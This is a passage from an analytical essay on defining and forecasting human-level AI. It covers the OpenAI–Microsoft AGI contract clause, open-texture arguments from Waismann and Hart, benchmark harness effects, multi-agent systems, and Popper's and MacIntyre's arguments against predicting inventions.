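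A clairvoyant would have to ask which work was valuable and how to measure "most". This didn't seem urgent in 2019. The Information reports that Microsoft executives had few reservations about the provision because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI also had an interest in the decision, since it stood to gain control of its technology by declaring AGI early. Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the declaration however capable the machine was.

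OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have tried a numerical criterion next. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 press report about their 2023 agreement. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this criterion was added to the older definition rather than replacing it.

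The companies' 2025 and 2026 announcements don't mention the threshold. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports a similar sum from Microsoft planning documents disclosed in court, where it was the target return on Microsoft's own investment. The documents make the size of the reported threshold more believable, but they don't show that the contract used it to define AGI.

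If the report is right, the threshold was more rigorous than the 2019 wording but much less relevant. A very good advertising system could generate $100 billion without being general, and a company that gave AGI away would earn nothing from it. The threshold was also open to some argument, because the systems only had to have "the ability to generate" the profits. An accountant can measure past profits but not the profits a system could make if its owner sold it differently.

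In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. A declaration could no longer end Microsoft's rights to models and products, which now ran through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. The announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition they would apply.

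The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which Microsoft's license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

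The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause is no longer in effect, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) supports this interpretation. It reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

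The companies tried a phrase, apparently a profit threshold, and a panel before settling on calendar dates, which need no definition of AGI. The April terms also changed who could sell OpenAI's models and capped what OpenAI would pay, so the companies may have given up the clause as part of a wider bargain rather than because AGI is too ambiguous for a contract. The history is better evidence that Microsoft didn't want OpenAI to be the only judge.

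### Comparing the two kinds of drift

Fixed criteria can stop matching the concept when people no longer think that passing the tests requires general intelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling a machine AGI once it satisfies the stricter criteria. Bettors gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak. The market is tiny, so the estimate isn't very reliable, but the idea is good because bettors can estimate how well a test fits the concept before any machine passes it.

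Human judges may raise their standard as machines improve and impressive feats become ordinary, or lower it as people get used to calling their software "AGI". Such drift is hard to detect. For example, panelists in LEAP rate how important they expect AI to be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered twice, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages alone don't show whether the panelists came to expect more from AI or applied the labels more loosely.

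The organizers could measure changes in the panel's standard for AGI by giving panelists the same descriptions of imaginary machines every few years and asking which ones qualify. If 40% of the panel accepted a description in 2026 and 60% accepted it in 2036, the standard would have fallen, or the panel's membership would have changed. Asking the same people again would help separate those explanations.

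For events a few years away, fixed criteria have a large advantage because forecasters quickly find out how they are doing. In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP also asked about a benchmark from METR, an AI evaluation group, that measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, based on the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed three weeks later, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts could see that progress was faster than they might have thought, without a panel having to agree on what intelligence is.

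That benchmark covers only software, and a test chosen now may be as irrelevant by 2050 as Montezuma's Revenge is today. For a date that far away, judges seem the better choice, provided they have a detailed definition and no financial interest in the answer. LEAP's AGI question has a fairly detailed definition. Its result would be more informative if the panel published the vote split and voted separately on performance and cost. Under the present rule, the result is the same whether 51% or 95% of panelists agree that AGI exists, and whether a panel rejects a machine because it thinks the machine can't do the work or only because it costs six times as much as a worker.

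## Cases that no definition foresees

A panel of judges and a fixed test both depend on wording written before the machine existed. Careful authors can remove the doubts they think of, but in "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our words for things in the world also leave room for doubts nobody has thought of yet. He called this open texture. If he was right, a definition of HLMI could look exact to everyone today and still leave it unclear whether some future machine meets it.

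### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's best-known example. In the example, someone claims there is a cat next door, goes to look, pats it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and their past use of the word "cat" doesn't favor either answer.

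Waismann distinguished cases that no definition foresees from vagueness, which a cutoff can remove, as when people agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. The word "gold" seems exact, since the metal can be identified by its spectrum. Waismann asked what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Nobody could have written a rule for that case, because nobody had reason to think of such radiation.

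The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". The word is not vague, but medicine has made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the fetus and a third to raise the child. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts explain that the word presupposed that these roles go together, and its open texture became evident when they no longer did. They add that not every case works this way. Many of the difficult cases for HLMI do, because its definitions use words such as "worker" and "task" that developed among people, each of whom has one body, one memory and one career.

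H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, applied the idea to rules in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but a child then arrives with an electric toy car that the lawmakers never considered. Hart thought that lawmakers don't know all the facts that will come up, and that their aim is partly unsettled as a result. Here they decided that peace in the park was worth keeping cars out, but not whether it was worth spoiling a child's game. Their original intention therefore doesn't settle the case, and someone has to make a new choice.

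Thornton warns in *Closing In on Open Texture* against stretching Hart's legal idea of open texture to cover Waismann's stricter philosophical one. Hart's version is closer to what forecasters need, because a forecasting question resembles a rule that someone has to apply to a particular case.

### The argument in premises

For definitions of HLMI, the argument goes like this:

1. A definition excludes only the doubts that its authors can imagine.
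2. New technology produces cases that they could not imagine.
3. So a definition that is precise today can fail to decide a case tomorrow.

Margalit, in *Open Texture*, similarly summarizes Waismann as saying that no set of rules can determine how a word applies in every possible situation, because we can't envisage all the situations.

Premise 1 is false as stated. The rule about tall men applies to men who haven't been born yet, and a definition that limits a machine to 100 kilograms applies to machines of any design. A general rule can decide cases its author never imagined, as long as its terms still make sense for them. It fails when a new case separates things its author assumed would stay together, as egg donation did with "mother" by letting one woman provide the egg and another give birth. Premise 1 should therefore be that a definition decides an unforeseen case only if the assumptions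 behind its words still hold. The conclusion then follows if new technology can break some of those assumptions.

This shows only that a definition can fail. That was enough for Waismann, who was attacking the view that a meaningful statement must be conclusively verifiable. He admitted that radiating gold doesn't occur, but replied that it might. A forecaster needs to know how likely such a case is, and looking at how well earlier wording fit later machines helps to estimate that.

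According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann doesn't satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters for AI as well. People can be unsure what a machine did, or sure what it did but unsure whether the definition covers it, and only the second doubt is open texture. A list of difficult cases can't include the ones nobody has imagined yet.

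### Does the system include its memory?

Many definitions and tests refer to an AI "system". GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, show how much a result can depend on what counts as part of the system. One score came from the standard harness, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other came from the provider adapter, which also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each amount of reasoning the testers allowed.

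| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the threshold were 90%, Astra would pass at every setting with the adapter and fail at every setting without it.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argues that evaluators should use the new settings because its products do.

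OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the argument is good. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and nobody who tests people has to decide whether a participant's memory is part of the participant, as those who test AI do. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes 62.7% as closer to the ability of a single model and 99.9% as the ability of a complete, optimized system, and points out that AI in actual use doesn't run as a model alone. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

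A definition could specify "the system as its developer sells it", which would count Astra's higher score if the adapter matches the product. It would then also have to cover tools that the model makes for itself. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote programs for particular games, including a maze solver and a program that modeled moving guards. ARC Prize counts those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. If OpenAI shipped the programs with its next model, a critic could say that the product now contains the answers, and OpenAI could reply that experienced workers also keep the tools they have made.

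### One machine or ten thousand

Muehlhauser's definition refers to "a machine", but it can be unclear what counts as one machine. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents, all running on one unreleased model, to find the Navier–Stokes proof. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes. One machine found the proof if a machine is a model, but thousands took part if a machine is a running copy of a model, and perhaps none of them could have done it alone.

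In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that AI might become general without any single general agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. One of these services develops new ones, so when a customer needs something that no existing service can do, it builds one that can. The collection as a whole can then do anything people ask for, even if no part of it can. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" has the same role in this model as "general" has in AGI.

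In the world Drexler describes, "machines can do every task" comes true, but "a machine can do every task" might never come true. A forecaster whose definition says "a machine" should therefore keep some probability for "never", even if they expect very fast progress. The Navier–Stokes agents match Drexler's picture only in part, because the thousands of agents ran on the same advanced model, whereas Drexler expected many systems built for different purposes.

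In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) develop a similar idea, which they call patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent gathers market news and company filings for a financial report, a second extracts the figures, a third analyzes the trends and a coordinator writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure toward such systems because a cheap specialist is often good enough. They describe patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

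Tomašev and colleagues also suggest recognizing patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking. The 10,000 agents would fail this test because they solved only one kind of problem. But the test requires deciding who belongs to the network. They would still count a network that hires human experts for narrow tasks as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", as long as the AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work. With enough hired experts, the network would presumably be an ordinary company using very good software rather than patchwork AGI.

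If groups of machines count, it is also unclear whom to compare them with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens collections of AI agents to human organizations, which can do far more than any of their members. A hospital, for example, treats patients that no surgeon could treat alone. If 10,000 agents count as one machine, perhaps they should be compared with a hospital rather than a surgeon. A wording such as "machines collectively, at no more than a worker's cost for each job" avoids the problem, because the employer compares prices and results without counting agents.

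### When a machine has help

Grace and colleagues' definition requires "unaided machines". At OpenAI, people chose the problems and started the agents, which then worked largely autonomously for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Astra, a different model, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof. Help from another model is not human help, and employers assign problems to human workers too. A definition could therefore count a machine as unaided if no person contributes between assigning the work and receiving the result.

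People can also help before the work is assigned. Smithsonian Magazine raises the question of whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians who were working on a similar breakthrough. OpenAI denies it. Records could in principle show whether the models had this data, but whether it would have made the proof "aided" depends on the definition, and the proposed clause doesn't cover help of this kind.

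A stricter clause could rule out all earlier human help, but this would exclude every language model, since they all learn from human writing. A clause that ruled out only unpublished work on the same problem might be reasonable in mathematics, but it would be odd in plumbing, where much of the skill has never been written down and a machine might have to learn it by watching plumbers.

Human checking is easier for a definition to cover. If the definition requires machines to do every task, they must do the checking too. If it requires only 90% of tasks, people could keep checking as part of the remaining 10%, and the other 90% could depend on that checking. A definition could allow a machine as much checking as a person's work normally gets, but that amount is based on the mistakes people make. Bridge designs, for example, get a lot of checking because people know how human engineers go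 wrong. Nobody would know how much checking a machine's work needs until they had seen its mistakes.

### A human standard that changes

The definitions also compare machines with human workers, who have begun using AI themselves. METR (2026) describes a study of whether AI makes software developers more productive. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concludes that its estimate of AI's benefits is probably too low, and expects the problem to get worse. Comparing a machine with unassisted programmers is also becoming more difficult, because programmers willing to work without AI are getting harder to find.

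If a definition requires machines to work "better and more cheaply" than workers who use AI, a machine could make those workers completely unnecessary and still not qualify. A worker who can use the same machine, and can tell which result is better, can always choose the better of the machine's work and their own. The machine can therefore match this worker but never do better, even if the worker only forwards its answers. The machine is always cheaper, because an employer who hires the worker pays for both. It could meet the definition only if workers made its results worse, for example by overruling correct answers.

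Even if the machine and the worker use different AI tools, improvements in the worker's tools can delay the date by years. Suppose a machine produces half as much as a worker in 2025 and its output grows by 20% a year. It catches up with the 2025 worker in ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years. If AI tools also raise the worker's output by 10% a year, catching up takes ln 2 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 8.0 years. Unless the forecaster specifies whether the comparison is with the 2025 worker or the worker with improving tools, the forecast could refer to either date.

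The simplest solution is to fix the standard at a particular year, as the LEAP panel does with human performance in 2025. This also keeps later brain implants and drugs that improve people's abilities from raising the standard. A clause that excluded "enhanced" people would have to distinguish an implant that improves memory from one that treats memory loss.

If the baseline year is 2025, the definition still has to say whether professionals' performance with AI counts, because many already used it then. A judge in 2045 will also need records of what people could do in 2025. Such records exist for some tests. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions players took to complete it. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. Nobody has comparable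 records for a year of a social worker's or construction manager's work.

### Tasks that appear and disappear

"Every task" could mean every task people did when the definition was written, or every task they do when the machine arrives. If it means the tasks people are still paid to do, a task drops off the list whenever machines take it over completely, and the remaining tasks are mostly ones machines can't yet do well. Machines could then keep improving for decades and never seem to reach "every task". If they took over all paid work, the list would be empty, and they would satisfy the definition trivially.

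A small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a machine counts as AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats AGI as a relation between an agent and a particular distribution of tasks, along with a measure of performance and a limit on resources. Suppose the threshold is an overall score of 90%, and a machine succeeds at 95% of routine office tasks and 40% of disputes with customers. It barely passes if disputes are 9% of the work, but scores 89.5% and fails if they are 10%. If automation leaves the office with fewer routine tasks, so that disputes make up 20% of the work, the same machine scores 84%.

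*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that claims of general intelligence are ill-posed unless they specify the distribution of tasks. That seems right, but the paper also holds that categorical assertions of general intelligence are not meaningful, which goes further than a forecaster needs. A forecaster can still make a definite claim, such as "at least 90% on this list of tasks with these weights."

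Freezing the list of occupations at a certain year makes the claim definite but ties it to that year's economy. In 1940, "computer" was a job title for a person who did calculations. Under a definition based on the occupations of that year, today's machines would count as having replaced those people, but programmers would be left out. A definition written now could similarly miss the supervision of AI agents, or some other occupation that will be common in 2050. Updating the list every five years would keep it more current, but then a forecast made in 2026 would be about a list that does not exist yet.

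### Machines that are partly human

Turing came across a related problem in 1950. He wanted to let engineers use any technique to build the machine in his game, but he also wanted to exclude people born in the usual way. He noticed that it was probably possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell, but few would call that building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers.

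That clause would admit a brain emulation, a program that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to behave like them. No one has built one for a human brain. An accurate emulation of a good accountant would do accounting as well as the accountant, and if it ran cheaply enough, it would meet many definitions of HLMI. But if the law recognized emulations as people, they might count as human workers too, and the same program could then be both the machine being judged and the standard for judging it. A definition could exclude programs copied from an individual's brain, but it would still be unclear whether to exclude a program that combines parts of several brains, or a language model trained to imitate one accountant from thirty years of emails.

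Turing's clause has the opposite effect on partly biological systems. Researchers have already connected living neurons to computer chips. If such a device could one day do bookkeeping for a tenth of a bookkeeper's wage, the clause would exclude it because neurons are not a digital computer. Someone interested in progress in software would have reason to exclude it, but someone interested in jobs would not.

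### Which cases the replies answer

Most of the strange cases that philosophers invent, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size, never happen. This is a good reason not to worry about brain emulations, neuron-based bookkeepers and enhanced workers, at least for someone who expects HLMI in the next ten years, but it is a weaker one for forecasts that extend to 2100. It doesn't apply to harnesses, groups of agents, human help or workers who use AI, because those cases have already happened. Definitions of HLMI are also more vulnerable to unforeseen cases than the definition of "cat", because they are meant to apply to a machine unlike any that existed when people wrote them.

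Hart also wrote, in a 1958 passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*, that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" if people are to communicate at all. A machine that did every job alone, in any harness, better than anyone and for a tenth of the price, would be HLMI by almost any definition. AI Impacts expects that a machine that matches people at every skill will be far better than them at many of those skills, so most comparisons between the two may not be close. But a forecast gives the first date on which a machine meets the definition, and a machine that only just meets it will probably be a doubtful case on at least one clause.

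*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the legal scholar Lon Fuller's argument that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself, even in clear cases. Fuller asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park would apply to a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant to keep it out. Similarly, if people relied on AI so much that they lost their own skills, machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" without improving at all. This would satisfy the wording of the HLMI definition, but hardly anyone who forecast HLMI had it in mind.

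A baseline year rules out that case and enhanced workers, and avoids most of the problems caused by workers who use AI. It doesn't settle whether a system includes its memory or whether 10,000 agents count as one machine.

| Difficult case | Has it happened? | Does a baseline year settle it? | Would a far more capable machine settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score depends on the harness | Yes | No | Yes, if it passes in every harness |
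| Many agents working together | Yes | No | Only if one agent can do all the work |
| Human help | Yes | No | Yes, if it needs none |
| Workers who use AI | Yes | Yes, if the definition says whether their AI counts | No, because they can use the new machine too |
| Enhanced workers | No | Yes | Probably |
| New and vanished tasks | Yes | Yes, but the list becomes outdated | Yes, if it can do both old and new tasks |
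| Emulations and living neurons | No, not at this level | No | No |

Some philosophers would reply that science can settle what a word covers. On the usual view, gold's atomic number determines what counts as gold, even for substances nobody has seen. If intelligence had a similarly simple nature, researchers might discover it and use it to settle the doubtful cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the theory behind this view, but they point out that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. HLMI is defined by jobs, costs and human workers, so a discovery about the nature of intelligence wouldn't show whether a network that hires human experts is doing its work unaided.

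*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives another reason not to wait for science to settle what counts as intelligence. "Intelligence" is partly a term of approval, like the contested terms in politics and art that the philosopher W. B. Gallie studied, so people who agree about what a machine can do may still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

### Settling a case when it arrives

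Shapiro and Roberts write that when an unexpected case turns up, people can decide it one way or the other, let the word have several meanings, or invent new words such as "gestational mother". ARC Prize did something like the last when it announced that it would report scores for both harnesses under separate labels. Forecasters can now specify which score they mean.

Older forecasts are harder to clarify. Someone who predicted a score of at least 90% by the end of September 2026 may not have had either harness in mind if they made the forecast before anyone distinguished the two. Choosing a harness afterward would give the forecast a definite result, but that result would depend partly on which harness was chosen.

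Hart thought it was a mistake to try to avoid such choices by fixing every meaning in advance, because that decides future cases "in the dark". He noted that legislatures sometimes set a general standard, such as a fair rate, and leave an agency to write detailed rules as it learns about each industry. A forecasting question can likewise authorize someone to rule on unforeseen cases. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who has that power and what they could gain from the ruling, as Microsoft had reason to ask about OpenAI.

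A forecasting question can also state its purpose. If the purpose is to find out when employers could do without human workers, a judge can count Astra's memory and the neuron-based bookkeeper, and can ignore how many agents do the work. The judge would still have to decide whether to count a network that hires a few human experts, because employers could then do without most workers but not all.

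## Whether an undiscovered technology can be predicted

A statement of purpose helps a judge decide whether a machine counts as HLMI, but only after the machine exists. Some philosophers, most famously Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, have argued that nobody can predict an invention that depends on knowledge people don't yet have. Popper and MacIntyre were criticizing theories of history and the social sciences, but if they are right, even a forecaster with a perfect definition couldn't give a rational date for HLMI.

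### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked "historicism", his name for the view that scientific laws make it possible to predict the course of history. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is an example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, lists five steps, of which the first three matter for forecasting:

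1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we can't predict the course of history.

McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus relied on the science of his day and couldn't have known what people would later learn about farming and population control.

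Step 1 is hard to deny, and it applies to HLMI even more than to history in general. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. According to the quotations in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought his argument ruled out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge could affect them. HLMI's arrival depends on new knowledge about as much as any event could.

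Popper found step 2 convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The word "only" makes this true by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares it to a professor telling a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know answers they don't know. That reasoning doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer. The article accepts that discoveries have often surprised everyone and probably will continue to do so. But this is a conclusion from experience, and it is itself a prediction about future knowledge based on a trend.

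Popper admitted that his short argument for step 2 wasn't a proof. He later offered a formal proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he inferred from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Because the proof covers only a predictor's own results, someone who knows more than others may still be able to predict what they will learn. A company with an unpublished proof, for example, can predict quite well what other mathematicians will learn when it publishes. But it can't do the same for proofs it hasn't found, and most people who forecast HLMI have no such inside knowledge.

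Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two steps if it means that we can't predict anything important about the future. As Mises Wire points out, someone could be ignorant of most future developments and still know that capitalism will end. Similarly, a forecaster of HLMI doesn't need to know everything researchers will discover, only how likely they are to have discovered enough by a certain date.

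### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre tells a story he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The predictor describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody can invent the wheel in that time because it has just been invented. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

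MacIntyre considers the objection that people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He replies that this concept was new but not radically new, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could put the two together. The same is true of HLMI, since anyone who knows what a machine is and what an accountant does can understand "a machine that does an accountant's job". MacIntyre's argument therefore doesn't rule out defining HLMI in advance. At most, it applies to the ideas that researchers need to build HLMI.

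MacIntyre also distinguishes rationally grounded prediction from foretelling. Legend credits Mother Shipton, a sixteenth-century English prophetess, with foretelling airplanes, but she had no evidence about when they would come. Someone forecasting HLMI needs a reason for the date as well as a description of the event.

The story works because describing a wheel is a large part of inventing it. In other cases, people can describe exactly what they are looking for and still not find it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2012 mathematicians knew what the hypothesis stated but had no proof. Someone could clearly predict that year that a proof would come by 2030 without knowing any of its steps.

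MacIntyre's second argument is about a computer program that picks out some unproved mathematical statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He thinks the program would need a procedure for telling provable statements from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But Church's result rules out only a procedure that is right about every statement. MacIntyre's program has to pick out only some, and a forecaster can tolerate a few mistakes.

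The ten-year limit weakens the argument further. The proofs must be short enough to write down in that time, and a computer could in principle check every possible proof of any fixed length, although this would take absurdly long. If the program found the proofs itself, it would be making the discoveries rather than predicting them, as in the story of the wheel. A program could avoid that problem by estimating the chance of a proof from experts' recent progress.

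### Capabilities without solutions

The Stone Age predictor could have said, "Within ten years, one person will be able to move a stone that now takes ten people." This predicts a function without describing the wheel, and the speaker may have no idea how anyone will do it. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments count against predicting a radically new design in detail, but they don't rule out predicting a function or giving a date for it. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* makes the related criticism that people who argue against forecasting science assume the goal is to predict particular discoveries.

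Muehlhauser thinks capabilities are probably easier to forecast than solutions. In his example, it is easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of chip will do it. He attributes this to stronger incentives for capabilities. Customers want cheap computation and mostly don't care how they get it, so when one design stops improving, engineers have good reason to try another.

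Suppose five designs each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a certain price by 2040. A forecaster should bet against any particular design, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The advantage shrinks if all five designs need the same missing idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has the idea in time, and each design then has a 60% chance of working. Each design still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%. Armstrong and Sotala similarly say that if several different insights could each lead to AI, not knowing what those insights are matters less, but that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that several would.

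### Dates from trends

Someone who can't describe an invention may still be able to estimate its date from a trend. For example, someone who knows nothing about future chips can calculate that if the price of computation halves every two years, it will fall a thousandfold in about twenty years, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the price halves every three years, the same fall will take about thirty.

Popper held that a trend isn't a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of a trend toward greater freedom that a pandemic or a new technology could interrupt. Astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself.

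This is a good reason not to be certain that a trend will continue, but a probabilistic forecast doesn't require certainty. The forecaster can ask what the trend depends on and how likely that is to last. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. By this test, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A forecaster can estimate the chance that both will last another twenty years. Popper didn't deny that trends are useful in practice.

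Mullins's 2012 review of past technology forecasts suggests that extrapolating measured trends is typically more accurate than expert judgment or any other method. Muehlhauser, who cites the review, describes it as the most exhaustive he had seen.

It is hard to find the right trend for forecasting HLMI. Forecasters have often estimated how much computation a human brain does and then predicted when a computer of that power would become affordable. Muehlhauser puts very little weight on this approach, partly because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude. One method implied that equivalent computing power was already available in 2015 for about $3 an hour. Other methods put the date around 2019 or between 2042 and 2087. If the first method was right, HLMI needed something besides cheap hardware, because no machine could do most people's jobs in 2015.

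Armstrong and Sotala describe this as the difference between "grind" and "insight". Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if it only needs a lot of work, but predicting when someone will have a new idea is much harder. A forecast that derives the date of AI from the growth of computing power assumes that AI needs only grind. They found that such forecasts often include no argument for this assumption.

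Even an insight can have a rough date. Armstrong and Sotala remark that the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested it wasn't about to be solved. One way to turn this into a number is to assume that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the problem's life, from the day someone poses it to the day someone solves it. If the problem has been open for a years, the chance that someone solves it within the next t years is then

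P = t / (a + t)

In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, so the chance of a proof by 2030 was 18/171, or about 11%, and the 50% date was 2165. This forecast requires no idea of what the proof would be, but the formula uses only the problem's age. A mathematician who had followed the progress of AI had good reason by 2025 to give a much higher probability.

### A conversation and a graphics chip

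People can describe what a technology will do long before they know how it will work, as Turing did with his game. He badly underestimated how much storage the machine would need, and even in 2013 neural networks weren't the experts' favorite route to HLMI. Yet nobody had to rewrite the game to test GPT-4.5, because the judges needed to see only the messages.

Similarly, some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set, according to Mises Wire.

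These examples show that people can sometimes predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will be designed. They don't show how often such predictions succeed, because people remember the ones that came true. Forecasts of what technology can't do may also be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala quote a remark attributed to a Boeing engineer about an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built."

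Engineers originally built graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, for example in video games, and AI researchers later found that they were very good at training neural networks. A forecaster in the 1990s could have predicted the speed of GPUs perfectly without foreseeing that this would become one of their most important uses. Muehlhauser notes that people often attribute the recent progress of neural networks to the combination of certain algorithms with GPUs, which makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and software.

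GPUs also complicate Muehlhauser's own example of computation per dollar. They get much of their speed by doing many operations at once, which helps only with work that divides into parts that don't have to wait for one another. If a fraction p of a program divides in this way and the chip works on n parts at a time, the program runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a new chip does a hundred operations at once, each as fast as before, so that it does a hundred times as many operations per second. A program in which 90% of the work can be divided runs only about 9 times faster, while one in which 99.9% can be divided runs about 91 times faster. The calculations in a neural network divide up unusually well, so the chip would be far more useful to an AI researcher than to someone running the first program. A forecast of "a hundred times more computation per dollar" would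 be correct for both, but anyone who took it to mean that the first program would run a hundred times faster would overestimate the speedup by a factor of about ten.

### What a functional definition takes for granted

A definition based on function can remain usable even if everyone is wrong about the mechanism. But people describe a function in terms of the technology and work of their own time, so the description usually includes assumptions about the machine's form, cost or uses.

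| Forecast | What it leaves open | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One person will move a stone that now takes ten people | Whether they use a wheel, a boat or an ox | That people will still want to move such stones |
| $1,000 will buy a hundred times as many operations per second | The design of the chip | That one operation is as useful as another |
| A machine will do 95% of today's occupations after at most six months of training each | How the machine works | That a machine learns one job at a time, as a person does |

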